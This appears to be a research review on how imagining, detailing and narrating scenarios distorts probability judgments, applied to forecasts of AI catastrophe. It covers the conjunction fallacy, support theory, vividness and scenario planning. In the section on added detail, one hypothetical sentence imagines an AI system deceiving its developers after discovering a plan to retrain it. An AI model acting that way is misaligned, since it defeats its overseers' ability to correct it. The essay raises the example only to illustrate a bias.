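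Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, tested whether repeatedly imagining an event always strengthens people's belief that it will happen, or does so only when they are unsure. In their first experiment, 32 young adults each chose events from a list of 46 everyday activities, such as going for a bike ride or visiting a museum. They picked five that could plausibly happen to them in the next month and five that could not. They imagined each event three times, for 15 seconds each, and after each time rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed it would happen.

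Repeatedly imagining the events didn't change belief in either the plausible or the implausible ones. For the plausible events, the data were about 11 times more likely if repetition had no effect than if it had one. For the implausible events, they were about seven times more likely. People formed pictures faster with repetition, and for the plausible events the time fell from about 13 seconds in the first round to under five in the third. Their pictures also became more detailed, but they didn't report that imagining had become easier. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how greater ease affects belief. Most ratings also started near one end of the scale, so belief in the plausible events had little room to rise.

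The second experiment had 69 participants, many of whom took part as practical work for a degree course. Each came up with five events that they were sure would happen in the next month and five that they were unsure about. This time imagining did become easier with repetition. Belief that the events would happen rose for the uncertain ones and stayed level for the certain ones. By the third round, the odds of an uncertain event getting a higher rating were 1.75 times what they had been in the first. For example, if 40% of people had first rated an event at 5 or above, about 54% would do so by the third round.

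There was strong evidence that belief rose for uncertain events. The data were about 83 times more likely if repetition had an effect than if it didn't. There was weaker evidence that belief rose more for uncertain events than for certain ones. That difference was statistically significant in the third round but not the second.

Ease seemed to account for the rise in belief. Once Garcia Jimenez and colleagues controlled for how easy each event was to imagine, repetition had no further detectable effect. Controlling for detail gave the same result, so the analysis can't separate the effect of ease from that of detail. Each person also gave all their ratings within moments of each other, and may have rated an event higher on everything because it felt right. Everyone imagined every event three times, so the study can't show whether merely answering the same question three times would have had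 the same effect.

Another possible explanation is that people changed their plans. Someone unsure about going to the cinema with friends may become keener to go after picturing the evening three times, and then has good reason to think they are more likely to go.

By contrast, repeatedly imagining how past events could have gone differently made those alternatives seem less plausible in *Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter, 2013). Undergraduates each supplied 105 memories, a third of them bad, a third good and a third neutral. A week later they imagined how the bad events could have gone better, the good ones worse and the neutral ones differently. For example, a student who had missed a film because a friend's credit card failed might imagine that the card had worked. The next day the students imagined half of these alternatives once more and the other half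 four more times, then rated their plausibility from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 30 students and included only alternatives they had not thought of before the study.

| How the imagined version differed from the real event | Plausibility after one repetition | Plausibility after four | Ease after one repetition | Ease after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 3.02 | 2.86 | 3.68 | 4.08 |
| Better | 2.89 | 2.59 | 3.52 | 3.96 |
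| Neither better nor worse | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.85 |

Repetition made the alternatives easier to imagine and more detailed, but slightly less plausible. So making an event easier to imagine does not always make people judge it more likely.

De Brigard and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what people can compare the imagined event with. Someone who imagines an alternative to a remembered event starts with a small change. As they go over it, they notice more ways in which it departs from what happened, and it seems less and less likely. A future event has no real version to compare it with. Other research on memory fits this explanation. When people repeatedly imagine a past event that never happened to them, they become more confident that it did, because they have no memory of a true version to compare it with.

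The explanation came after the result. Nobody in the experiment imagined future events, so the contrast rests on comparing separate studies with different measures. The changes in plausibility were small, from 0.07 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Still, the explanation would account for why Garcia Jimenez and colleagues found that repetition has no effect on events people feel sure about. A person who has no bicycle can compare an imagined bike ride with a fact they are sure of, much as the student at the cinema can.

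### Recalling a few examples or many

None of these experiments separates the feeling of ease from what people imagine. Experiments in which people recall few or many examples were designed to separate the two. Schwarz and colleagues found that people rated themselves as less assertive after recalling twelve assertive acts than after recalling six, and as more assertive after recalling twelve unassertive acts than after recalling six.

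To test whether the feeling of difficulty was responsible, the researchers had people listen to slowed-down new-age music as they wrote. They told some people that the music would help them remember being assertive and others that it would help them remember being unassertive. When the music could explain how easy or hard recall had felt, the result reversed, and people who listed twelve assertive acts rated themselves as more assertive than people who listed six. These people seemed to have discounted the feeling and relied on the number of examples instead.

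Wänke and colleagues applied the same idea in 1995 to a judgment of frequency, which is closer to a forecast. Participants wrote down ten words with T as the third letter and ten beginning with T, then judged which kind was more common. Some wrote the words beginning with T on paper printed with rows of pale blue T's. Those who were told that the paper would make the task easier gave lower estimates of how common such words were than people with blank paper did, and those who were told it would make the task harder gave higher estimates. Everybody listed the same number of words, so the amount recalled can't explain the difference.

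The original evidence from these experiments was weak. Replication Index reviewed the statistics. The first assertiveness experiment had 36 participants, and its result narrowly missed statistical significance. The second, larger experiment reached significance. The overall pattern in the music experiment was significant, but the most important comparisons involved about 20 people each and were not significant on their own. Over the next 25 years, other researchers reported replicating the original finding, mostly with small groups. One of these studies had 20 participants and found a difference of 1.15 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. None of the results was strong, and so many were only just significant that chance is an unlikely explanation.

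Judging by their test statistics, the two large replications that failed found differences of only about 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. The one with the nationally representative sample was part of a project that repeated 12 experiments, and the other 11 succeeded. Its failure is therefore unlikely to be due to the sample or the researchers' competence.

The meta-analysis by Weingarten and Hutchinson is more favourable. In experiments meant to reproduce the original effect, the average correlation between the number of examples people had to recall and their judgments was 0.25, or about half a standard deviation. Unpublished studies found smaller effects than published ones, so some correction for publication bias is necessary. The corrected correlation was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the method, or about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The same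 method gave a corrected effect close to zero for studies that measured something only indirectly connected to what people had recalled, such as how far away New York felt after they listed its good points.

Much depends on which correction is right, but the two large replications are better evidence than either correction because their results don't depend on guessing what other researchers left unpublished. However, both tested assertiveness, about which people have settled views. Replication Index found 36 studies with statistics strong enough to make a real effect likely. It suggests that ease could have mattered in some of them because people had little stored knowledge to go on, for example when they said how much they would pay for a trip to England after learning about its attractions. In others, people rated how well they remembered particular events, such as a New Year's Eve, and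 it suggests that people may use ease to judge their own memory but not other things. Even among the 36, it estimated that fewer than half of exact repeats with the same number of participants would reach significance.

A newer test doesn't support the theory. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm studied how people come to like or dislike something because they keep seeing it alongside pleasant or unpleasant things (*Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*). In two experiments with 392 participants in total, people recalled either a few or many of those things before giving their opinion. The researchers committed to their analysis in advance, so they couldn't search for a favourable result. Recalling many felt harder, as intended, but they found no evidence that this difficulty changed what people liked.

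### How far to trust the imagination effect

Doubts about the effect of felt ease don't directly undermine the finding that imagining an event raises its judged likelihood, because people can be influenced by what they imagined without noticing how hard it was to imagine. The finding about imagining is better supported, though the gap is smaller than one would expect from the number of studies.

Psychologists have found the effect with elections, sports, arrests, prizes, illnesses and everyday plans, and with good events as well as bad ones. But several of the early papers share authors, and researchers mostly tested the idea on new events rather than repeating old experiments with many more people. Journals in that period also favoured significant results. The one replication that FORRT lists for Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper is of the letter task, in which people search their memory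 rather than imagine a future. The repeated-imagining studies are more recent and came partly from another country, but they had 22 to 69 participants, and the same few Harvard researchers worked on several of them.

The experiment with hard-to-picture symptoms deserves particular caution because it is the main evidence that imagining an event can lower estimates of its likelihood, and because its explanation, like that of the assertiveness experiments, relies on the feeling of difficulty.

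People may also give the answer they think researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. If a researcher asks someone to imagine Carter winning and then asks how likely a Carter victory is, the connection isn't hard to guess. Some designs are less open to this. De Brigard and colleagues disguised their study as a test of recognition memory and interviewed the students afterwards to check that the disguise had worked. Their results went against what a student who guessed the purpose would probably have expected. Koehler and Macchi changed only the phrasing of a statistic. In experiments on recalling examples, another researcher had proposed that asking people how hard the task was before asking for their judgment might reveal the purpose, but Weingarten and Hutchinson found that the order of the questions made little difference.

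### From everyday events to AI forecasts

The events in most of these studies were personal, familiar and soon to happen. The participants were mostly students who gave quick ratings straight after the task. People forecasting AI are usually judging something unprecedented that is years or decades away, and they may have thought about it for a long time. Some of the findings should therefore apply to AI forecasts better than others.

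Imagining an outcome seems to make people judge it more likely, whichever outcome the researcher chooses. If the effect applies to AI, a forecaster who imagines an AI takeover will raise their estimate of catastrophe, and one who imagines AI curing diseases will raise their estimate of cures. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect a general bias towards pessimism or optimism. Any bias would depend on which futures people tend to imagine and how convincing they can make them.

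Repetition strengthened belief in events that people were unsure about, but not in events they had already decided on. By analogy, imagining more scenarios would barely change Yampolskiy's 99% or LeCun's near-zero, and would most affect people in between. But people can judge what will happen in their own coming month from their habits and diary, and few have anything as solid to consult about AI. Judging AI may be more like judging trivia, where repetition has a stronger effect. People rate a statement as more true if they have met it before, even when it contradicts what they know. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues cite a study in which repetition raised the rated truth of the statement that the earth is a perfect square, though people still judged it false. Hearing many times that AI will kill everyone, or that AI is only a tool, might make the claim more credible in the same way.

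Nobody knows how the effect of repeated imagining adds up over years, because the experiments tested only a few repetitions within a few days. In the study of uncertain events, the increase in belief from the second round to the third was only marginally significant, so it's unclear whether belief keeps rising or soon levels off. Observing people who work on AI risk wouldn't answer the question either, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose work that involves imagining its harms.

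The result on alternative pasts suggests that repeatedly imagining a scenario might sometimes lower estimates of its likelihood. Suppose a forecaster imagines AI systems running most companies by a certain year, and that year arrives without it happening. The forecaster can now compare the scenario with what they remember, and going over it again will bring out the differences. Comparing the scenario's opening steps with what companies and governments are doing now could provide some of the same benefit earlier. No experiment has tested either possibility.

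Expertise might protect forecasters from this effect, but the evidence is poor. Weingarten and Hutchinson found smaller effects among people who had firm attitudes or expertise in the subject, as one would expect if knowledge outweighs a passing feeling. But they found this in the same studies whose average effect may be close to zero. An expert on AI systems also may not be an expert on how societies respond to them, and would then have to imagine that response like anyone else.

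The sizes of these effects don't transfer to estimates of AI catastrophe. The factor of 1.75 is an increase in the odds that people chose a higher number on a seven-point scale, not in the odds they would give for an event. It therefore doesn't imply that three sessions of imagining would raise a 5% estimate of catastrophe to about 8%. Carroll's election experiment is closer to a forecast, but both of its outcomes were quite likely. Estimates of AI catastrophe are often a few percent or less, and at that level a small influence could multiply an estimate several times or leave it unchanged.

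The DNA experiments did deal with small chances, and they may be the most useful for questions about ordinary AI accidents. A company could report that an AI agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting a customer's files on any given job, or that about 1,000 customers would lose files over a million jobs. The two statements describe the same risk, but readers of the second can easily imagine being one of the 1,000. The risk of human extinction can't be reworded this way, because there is only one humanity and so no similar cases to picture. If the mock jurors are a guide, people may give a small chance of extinction less weight than the same chance of something that happens to a few people in every thousand.

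## Experiments that add detail or a story to an event

In the experiments on imagining, people pictured an event that a researcher had described. Someone who writes a scenario also adds a cause, a motive and a series of steps. These details usually make the event easier to picture, but they can't make it more probable.

Adding detail to an event cannot make it more likely. Suppose a company loses control of an AI system in 12 of 100 equally likely futures, and in seven of those 12 it does so because hackers steal the system. The detailed event, losing control because of hackers, then happens in only seven futures. In general, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which is at most P(A) because P(B given A) is at most 1. P(A and B) equals P(A) only if B is certain to accompany A, as in "a company loses control of an AI system that runs on electricity".

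### The forecasters in Istanbul

Yudkowsky's example of professional forecasters whose answers broke this rule comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). The 115 participants were attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of only a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both the break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and their average was 0.47%. Both averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.

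The average estimate was also lower for a 30% fall in American oil consumption alone (0.22%) than for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%). Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because a fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. In another test, students put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood at 3.1%.

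Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The higher estimate was not necessarily less accurate, because reading about the invasion may have made the second group think of a way the event could happen that the first group had overlooked.

A detail seems to raise estimates most when it explains the event and people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Tversky and Kahneman told students about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and asked them to rank the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that finding also gave a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. If AI scenarios work the same way, "an AI system deceives its developers" will seem more likely to readers who also learn that the system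 had discovered a plan to retrain it.

Detail can also affect what people say they would pay. Yudkowsky describes a 1993 study in which researchers asked business students about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, one group offered $17.19 for the flight home alone, another offered $13.90 for both flights, and a third offered $7.44 for the entire trip, although that policy covered everything the others did. Perhaps "the entire trip" doesn't bring a particular attack to mind as a flight does.

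### Did people misread the question?

Psychologists have argued over these results for decades, mostly about another problem from the 1983 paper. The problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most of the students, 85%, chose the second answer, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

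The main objection is that these students may have understood the question differently than intended. Seeing the two statements side by side, they might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, because otherwise the comparison would be odd. They might also have taken "probable" to mean "plausible", or "and" to mean "or" or "if". Under any of these readings, their answer could be reasonable.

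Tversky and Kahneman themselves tried to rule out some of these readings. When they reworded the shorter statement to make clear that it left Linda's feminism open, 57% still rated the longer one as more likely. When they asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the longer one. Both rates are lower than 85% but still majorities.

Later researchers used stricter controls, which the psychologist Katya Tentori reviews in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* Some added "a bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option, so that people had no reason to read "a bank teller" that way. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson had people bet on events and reminded them that both parts had to happen for the longer bet to pay, but people still often made the error. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the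 conjunction fallacy*, found the error as often in bets as in probability judgments. Other critics blamed the ambiguity of "and", but Tentori and Crupi (2012) applied those critics' own check in two new experiments and got results that contradicted theirs. Tentori concludes that misreading inflated the original error rates, but that even with careful wording, more than half of judgments can be wrong in a suitable scenario.

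The objection is weaker against the Istanbul result. The forecasters who judged only the diplomatic break never saw the version with Poland, so they had no reason to take the question as excluding an invasion. The group that saw both events might have estimated the chance of a break if Russia invaded, which could reasonably be much higher. Tversky and Kahneman tested this kind of misreading by asking students about a health survey of men. For the percentage who were over 55 and had had a heart attack, 65% of the students gave a higher figure than they gave for heart attacks at any age. Those students' estimates for the combination averaged 45%. Another group estimated the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, averaging 59%. The students who made the error had therefore not simply answered the "if" question, though Tversky and Kahneman thought that the higher "if" figure had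 raised their answers.

The Linda result also holds up in a large replication. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, gave 1,032 people one version each and asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit it. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Changing "and feminists" to "and are feminists", which is harder to read as "or", made no real difference. But a parallel problem about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, did not show the effect. The average estimates were 18.4 of 100 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists.

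### Which details mislead, and whom

Adding a detail doesn't always raise estimates. In the 1983 experiments, people judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" to be less probable than either half alone, because the halves clash.

Tentori and colleagues tested whether a detail has to be probable to mislead people. They described O., who has a degree in violin performance, and asked which was most probable: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. People thought O. more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons. But of those who wrongly chose one of the two combinations, 83% chose the one with music lessons, the detail that the violin degree supported.

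The Linda effect may therefore depend more on how well a detail fits the description than on how easily people can picture it. Ease of imagining seems more relevant to the Polish invasion, which suggests to forecasters how the diplomatic break could happen. An AI scenario usually has both kinds of detail, because writers pick steps that lead to the ending and suit the character they have given the system.

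People make this error even in subjects they know well. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by how likely they were in patients with a given illness. On average, 91% of the rankings put an unlikely symptom paired with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more, at least when people could compare the two statements directly. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the Linda problem.

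The error rate in the heart attack problem also fell, from 65% to 25%, when Tversky and Kahneman asked about 100 men instead of percentages. It fell to 11% when they also had people first estimate how many of the men were over 55. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people like Linda, but not their errors about drawing poker chips from bags.

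### Naming the parts of an event

Adding a detail narrows an event, but a writer can describe the same event in more detail by naming some of its parts and ending with "or any other kind". Psychologists call this unpacking. Because the event is the same, the estimate should not change.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who proposed the temporary-belief account, explained why it often rises in *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of the focal event A (the one the person has been asked about) against the alternative B is:

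P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a forecaster gives "an AI catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9, and so estimates the probability of catastrophe at 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Someone then rewords "an AI catastrophe" as "a catastrophe through an engineered pandemic, a war, an attack on infrastructure, a gradual loss of control, or any other route". The meaning is the same, but the four examples remind the forecaster of evidence that "catastrophe" alone did not, and the support rises to 1.8. The estimate becomes 1.8 / (1.8 + 9), or about 17%. Naming several ways for things to go well would raise the 9 and lower the estimate.

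The theory also predicts that when people judge the parts of an event separately, their estimates usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole event. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed this, and the excess was larger when people estimated probabilities than when they estimated frequencies.

Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's estimates for an event and its opposite can add up to more or less than 100%. The formula doesn't account for this, because it implies that a forecaster who gives 10% to catastrophe will give 90% to no catastrophe.

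Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates either. Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus Atypical Unpacking*, found that naming typical examples made little difference and naming atypical ones could lower estimates. People gave a lower chance that a death was due to disease when the question named pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis before "any other disease". Weak examples seem to draw attention away from strong ones. A list of far-fetched AI disasters could likewise make a forecaster less worried than the plain word "catastrophe" would.

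Leaving parts out has a larger and better-known effect. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. The full diagram named six causes, including the battery and the fuel system, and had a branch for "all other problems", to which people gave about 8%. Another group saw a diagram without three of the named causes, which the first group had given a total of 39%. If the second group had accounted for the missing causes, they would have given "all other problems" about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

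A forecaster who works from a published list of routes to AI catastrophe may make this error by overlooking routes that aren't on the list. Yudkowsky points out that extinction could come from any of the known dangers or from one that nobody foresaw, but that a prophecy made of alternatives sounds awkward and unpoetic. People may also forget safeguards or benefits that aren't on a list, so the error can make AI look either better or worse than it is.

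### Vivid writing and belief

A writer can also make the prose of a scenario more striking without changing the facts, but the evidence that this changes what readers believe is weak. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), the psychologists Taylor and Thompson reviewed experiments that compared vivid and dull information. They found little sign that concrete language, photographs or video made a message more persuasive. The main exception was that one person's story often influenced people more than statistics about many people.

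Even that exception depends on the outcome measured. A 2015 meta-analysis by Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics influenced people's beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more influence on what people intended to do. A vivid account of an AI disaster might therefore make readers want to act without making them think the disaster much more likely.

Stories seem to last longer in memory than statistics. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann gave people information about products, either as a statistic summarising many reviews or as a story about a single review. After a day, the effect on people's beliefs had faded by an average of 73% for statistics and 32% for stories. Graeber and colleagues attributed the difference to the match between a story's details and whatever later prompts people to remember it. Similarity plays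 much the same role in Bordalo and colleagues' model. A forecaster who reads a survey of expert estimates and a story about an AI takeover in the same week may later remember mostly the story.

People can also feel differently about the same probability depending on the reasons given for it. *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts* (Flugstad and Windschitl, 2003) asked 126 students to imagine needing surgery. The doctor listed several factors, most of them encouraging or most of them discouraging, and then said that, given all of them, the chance of failure was 10% or 20%. The students rated their optimism from 1 to 9. Encouraging reasons raised it by 0.81 standard deviations, while the lower chance of failure raised it by only 0.34. Students who heard good reasons and a 20% chance of failure were slightly more optimistic than those who heard bad reasons and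 a 10% chance (6.6 against 5.9), though this difference could be due to chance.

The doctor had already taken the reasons into account, so those reasons should not have changed how the students interpreted the figure. Similarly, a 10% chance of AI catastrophe may alarm readers more after a list of dangers than after a list of safeguards. Their greater alarm doesn't show that they think the chance is higher than 10%.

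### Personal stories written with AI

In 2026, two teams published randomised trials in which AI wrote, or helped people write, stories about possible futures. Neither was about AI risk, but both tested something close to a personalised scenario.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, showed American parents two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some parents read a factual report. Others read letters written by an AI model, which seemed to come from either a stranger or their own child in 2050. The letters from the child used the child's name, age and location. The analysis covered 1,654 parents.

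Compared with the report, the stranger's letters raised empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.63 points and the child's letters raised it by 0.54. But support for a package of climate policies barely changed (-0.01 and -0.05 on a seven-point scale). Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Those who read letters were three to four percentage points more likely to donate, but that difference could be due to chance.

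Powdthavee and colleagues also asked parents how likely each future was, again on a seven-point scale. Parents who read letters rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. The letters had no clear effect on how likely parents thought the bad future was. If a more personal description were enough to make an outcome seem more likely, parents who read letters should have rated both futures as more likely. The researchers suggest that seeing the two futures together may have made the good one look harder to reach.

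This result is tentative because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. They also kept only parents who had read about both futures, which left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups. The parents who stayed with the letters may have differed from those who stayed with the report. Parents also didn't find the letters clearly more vivid or realistic than the report, so the trial can't show what effect vividness has.

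In the other trial, people wrote the story themselves. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that asks someone about their life, writes the opening of a story about an event that affects them, and suggests continuations as they write what happens next. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the event was a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist after cuts to research training. In the second, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. Some people instead read a story by an expert, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

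| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The figures are in standard deviations. Co-writing made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but it changed policy views much more for satellites than for science funding. The comparison with the expert's story is not quite fair for science funding, because that story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, so it differed from the co-written stories in subject as well as method.

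None of these figures is a probability, and people can feel close to a risk without judging it probable. A pilot's husband may feel very close to the risk of a plane crash while knowing that crashes are rare. Feeling closer to an event may also be the right response to learning how it would affect one's own life, even if it is no more likely than before. Psychologists often count likelihood as one part of closeness, along with time, place and social connection, so we can't tell from a higher closeness score whether someone now thinks the event is more likely.

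The effects also depended on what people already knew. Among people unfamiliar with science funding, co-writing made the risk feel 0.55 standard deviations closer than the expert's story did, compared with 0.16 among everyone else. Co-writing barely changed the policy views of the more familiar group. In the satellite experiment, the effects were again larger among less familiar people, but the difference was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing. If the same pattern holds for AI, a personal story about losing control of AI systems would affect a member of the public more than a researcher who already knows the arguments.

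## Studies of scenario planning and of experts who use scenarios

People in the trials with letters and co-written stories dealt with only one or two futures. Organisations that plan with scenarios usually write several, partly so that nobody becomes too attached to one. They have done this for more than half a century, so there should be some evidence on whether detailed stories about the future improve people's judgment.

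The strategist Herman Kahn did much to popularise scenario planning. In the 1950s, at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, he described step by step how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, so that officials would think about wars they would rather not imagine. The oil company Shell took up scenarios in the late 1960s, and other companies noticed when it coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 1981, 38% of the companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American firms, said they used scenario planning.

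Planners often start scenarios with two important uncertainties. For AI, a planner might choose how fast systems improve and whether governments cooperate to control them. Combining fast or slow improvement with cooperation or rivalry gives four futures, and the planner turns each into a story. Planners usually don't say how probable each story is. They look for decisions that would work out in most of the four. Arie de Geus, who ran planning at Shell, said the purpose was "changing minds, not making plans".

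### Using one bias against another

When people give a range that they are 90% sure will contain a future figure, such as next year's sales, the range tends to be too narrow. Supporters of scenario planning attribute this overconfidence to picturing only one future. They expect people who also imagine a slump and a boom to give wider ranges.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, suggested that scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another. Detail makes a story seem more probable than it is, which can help someone who had underestimated its probability. Suppose a manager estimates a 2% chance of a collapse in demand when the real chance is 10%. A detailed story about the collapse might raise the estimate to 9%, which is an improvement even if the story contains no evidence. But if the manager had started at 10%, the same change in the odds would raise the estimate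 to about 35%.

On this account, scenarios help only people whose estimates start out too low. Nobody knows whether a forecaster's 2% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is too low.

Schoemaker tested the idea on business students, who forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the study had no control group, so the ranges might have widened because the students were considering the questions a second time.

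In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked 186 people to read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then make forecasts for the next fifty years on subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

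The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence in a forecast from uncertainty about the quantity being forecast, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. For example, someone can give a wide range for world population in fifty years and still feel sure that the range is right.

Organisations can also use scenarios as advice alongside a statistical forecast. In an experiment reported in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) gave participants past data, a model's forecast, and either a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. Participants then made forecasts alone and in groups.

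*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that when people judged what a scenario implied, they made more extreme forecasts, and were more confident in them, if they had also seen the opposite scenario. Opposite scenarios might therefore not balance each other, and reading *AI 2040: Plan A* alongside *AI 2027* might make the bad future look worse and the good one better.

### Experts judging real investments

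Phadnis and colleagues studied experts making judgments that mattered to them. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted advice on what to build over the next 30 years. The experts included owners of freight companies, transport executives and government planners.

In two of the workshops, each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment, such as a road or a rail line, and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one of several scenarios to read and discuss with others who had the same one. The experts answered the questions again, heard about all the scenarios, and answered a third time.

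At the workshop at an ocean port, seeing several scenarios changed nearly 70% of the experts' judgments but barely moved their average confidence, which went from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty.

Judgments tended to shift in the direction suggested by the single scenario a group had considered. After that stage, 288 of the 404 judgments at the port had changed. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgments moved in the investment's favour, compared with 47% overall. When a group had found an investment wasteful, 69% moved against it, compared with 53% overall.

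Each expert had read about a randomly chosen future, but the questions were about what the agency should actually do over 30 years, so some of the change in their answers was probably distortion. The discussions may also have taught the experts something useful about an investment, such as a weakness they had overlooked. Similarly, a panel that spends a morning on one AI takeover scenario may come to favour policies that suit it, both because the panel learned something and because the scenario distorted its judgment.

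The experts changed only 37% of the judgments they had been certain about. This fits the finding that repeatedly imagining an event doesn't change people's belief in it when they already feel sure. But a judgment already at the top of the confidence scale could not become any firmer, which would also reduce the number of changes.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and more flexible approaches, such as setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50% after the experts saw several scenarios. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

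### Probabilities that add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for nearly twenty years and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes generally forecast better, but they did badly in an exercise with scenarios.

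Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada and about Japan's economy. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, describes the Canadian exercise. Experts first gave probabilities for the simple question, and these added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the possibilities into many narrower ones that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of ill feeling. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%.

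Tetlock explains that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", which makes it harder to keep the other possibilities in mind (quoted in Econlib, 2006). Foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss strange possibilities, which protected them from the error. Specialists can probably also think of believable details for more possibilities, so expertise alone may not protect AI forecasters who work through long lists of takeover scenarios.

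People who run such exercises usually ask participants to bring the total back to 100%, but this doesn't necessarily remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts by giving Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. After thinking about many routes to a break-up, the expert gives them a total of 78% but leaves the chance of staying together at 80%. Dividing both figures by 1.58 makes them add up to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 49%, more than twice the original estimate. In Tetlock's exercise, the foxes' adjusted forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

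The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the impossible totals. Canada did not break up, so anything that raised the experts' estimates of a break-up would have made them less accurate. But Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. If the vote had gone the other way, the experts who took the break-up scenarios most seriously might have looked right, but the totals of 158% and 209% would still have been wrong.

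### Stories without probabilities

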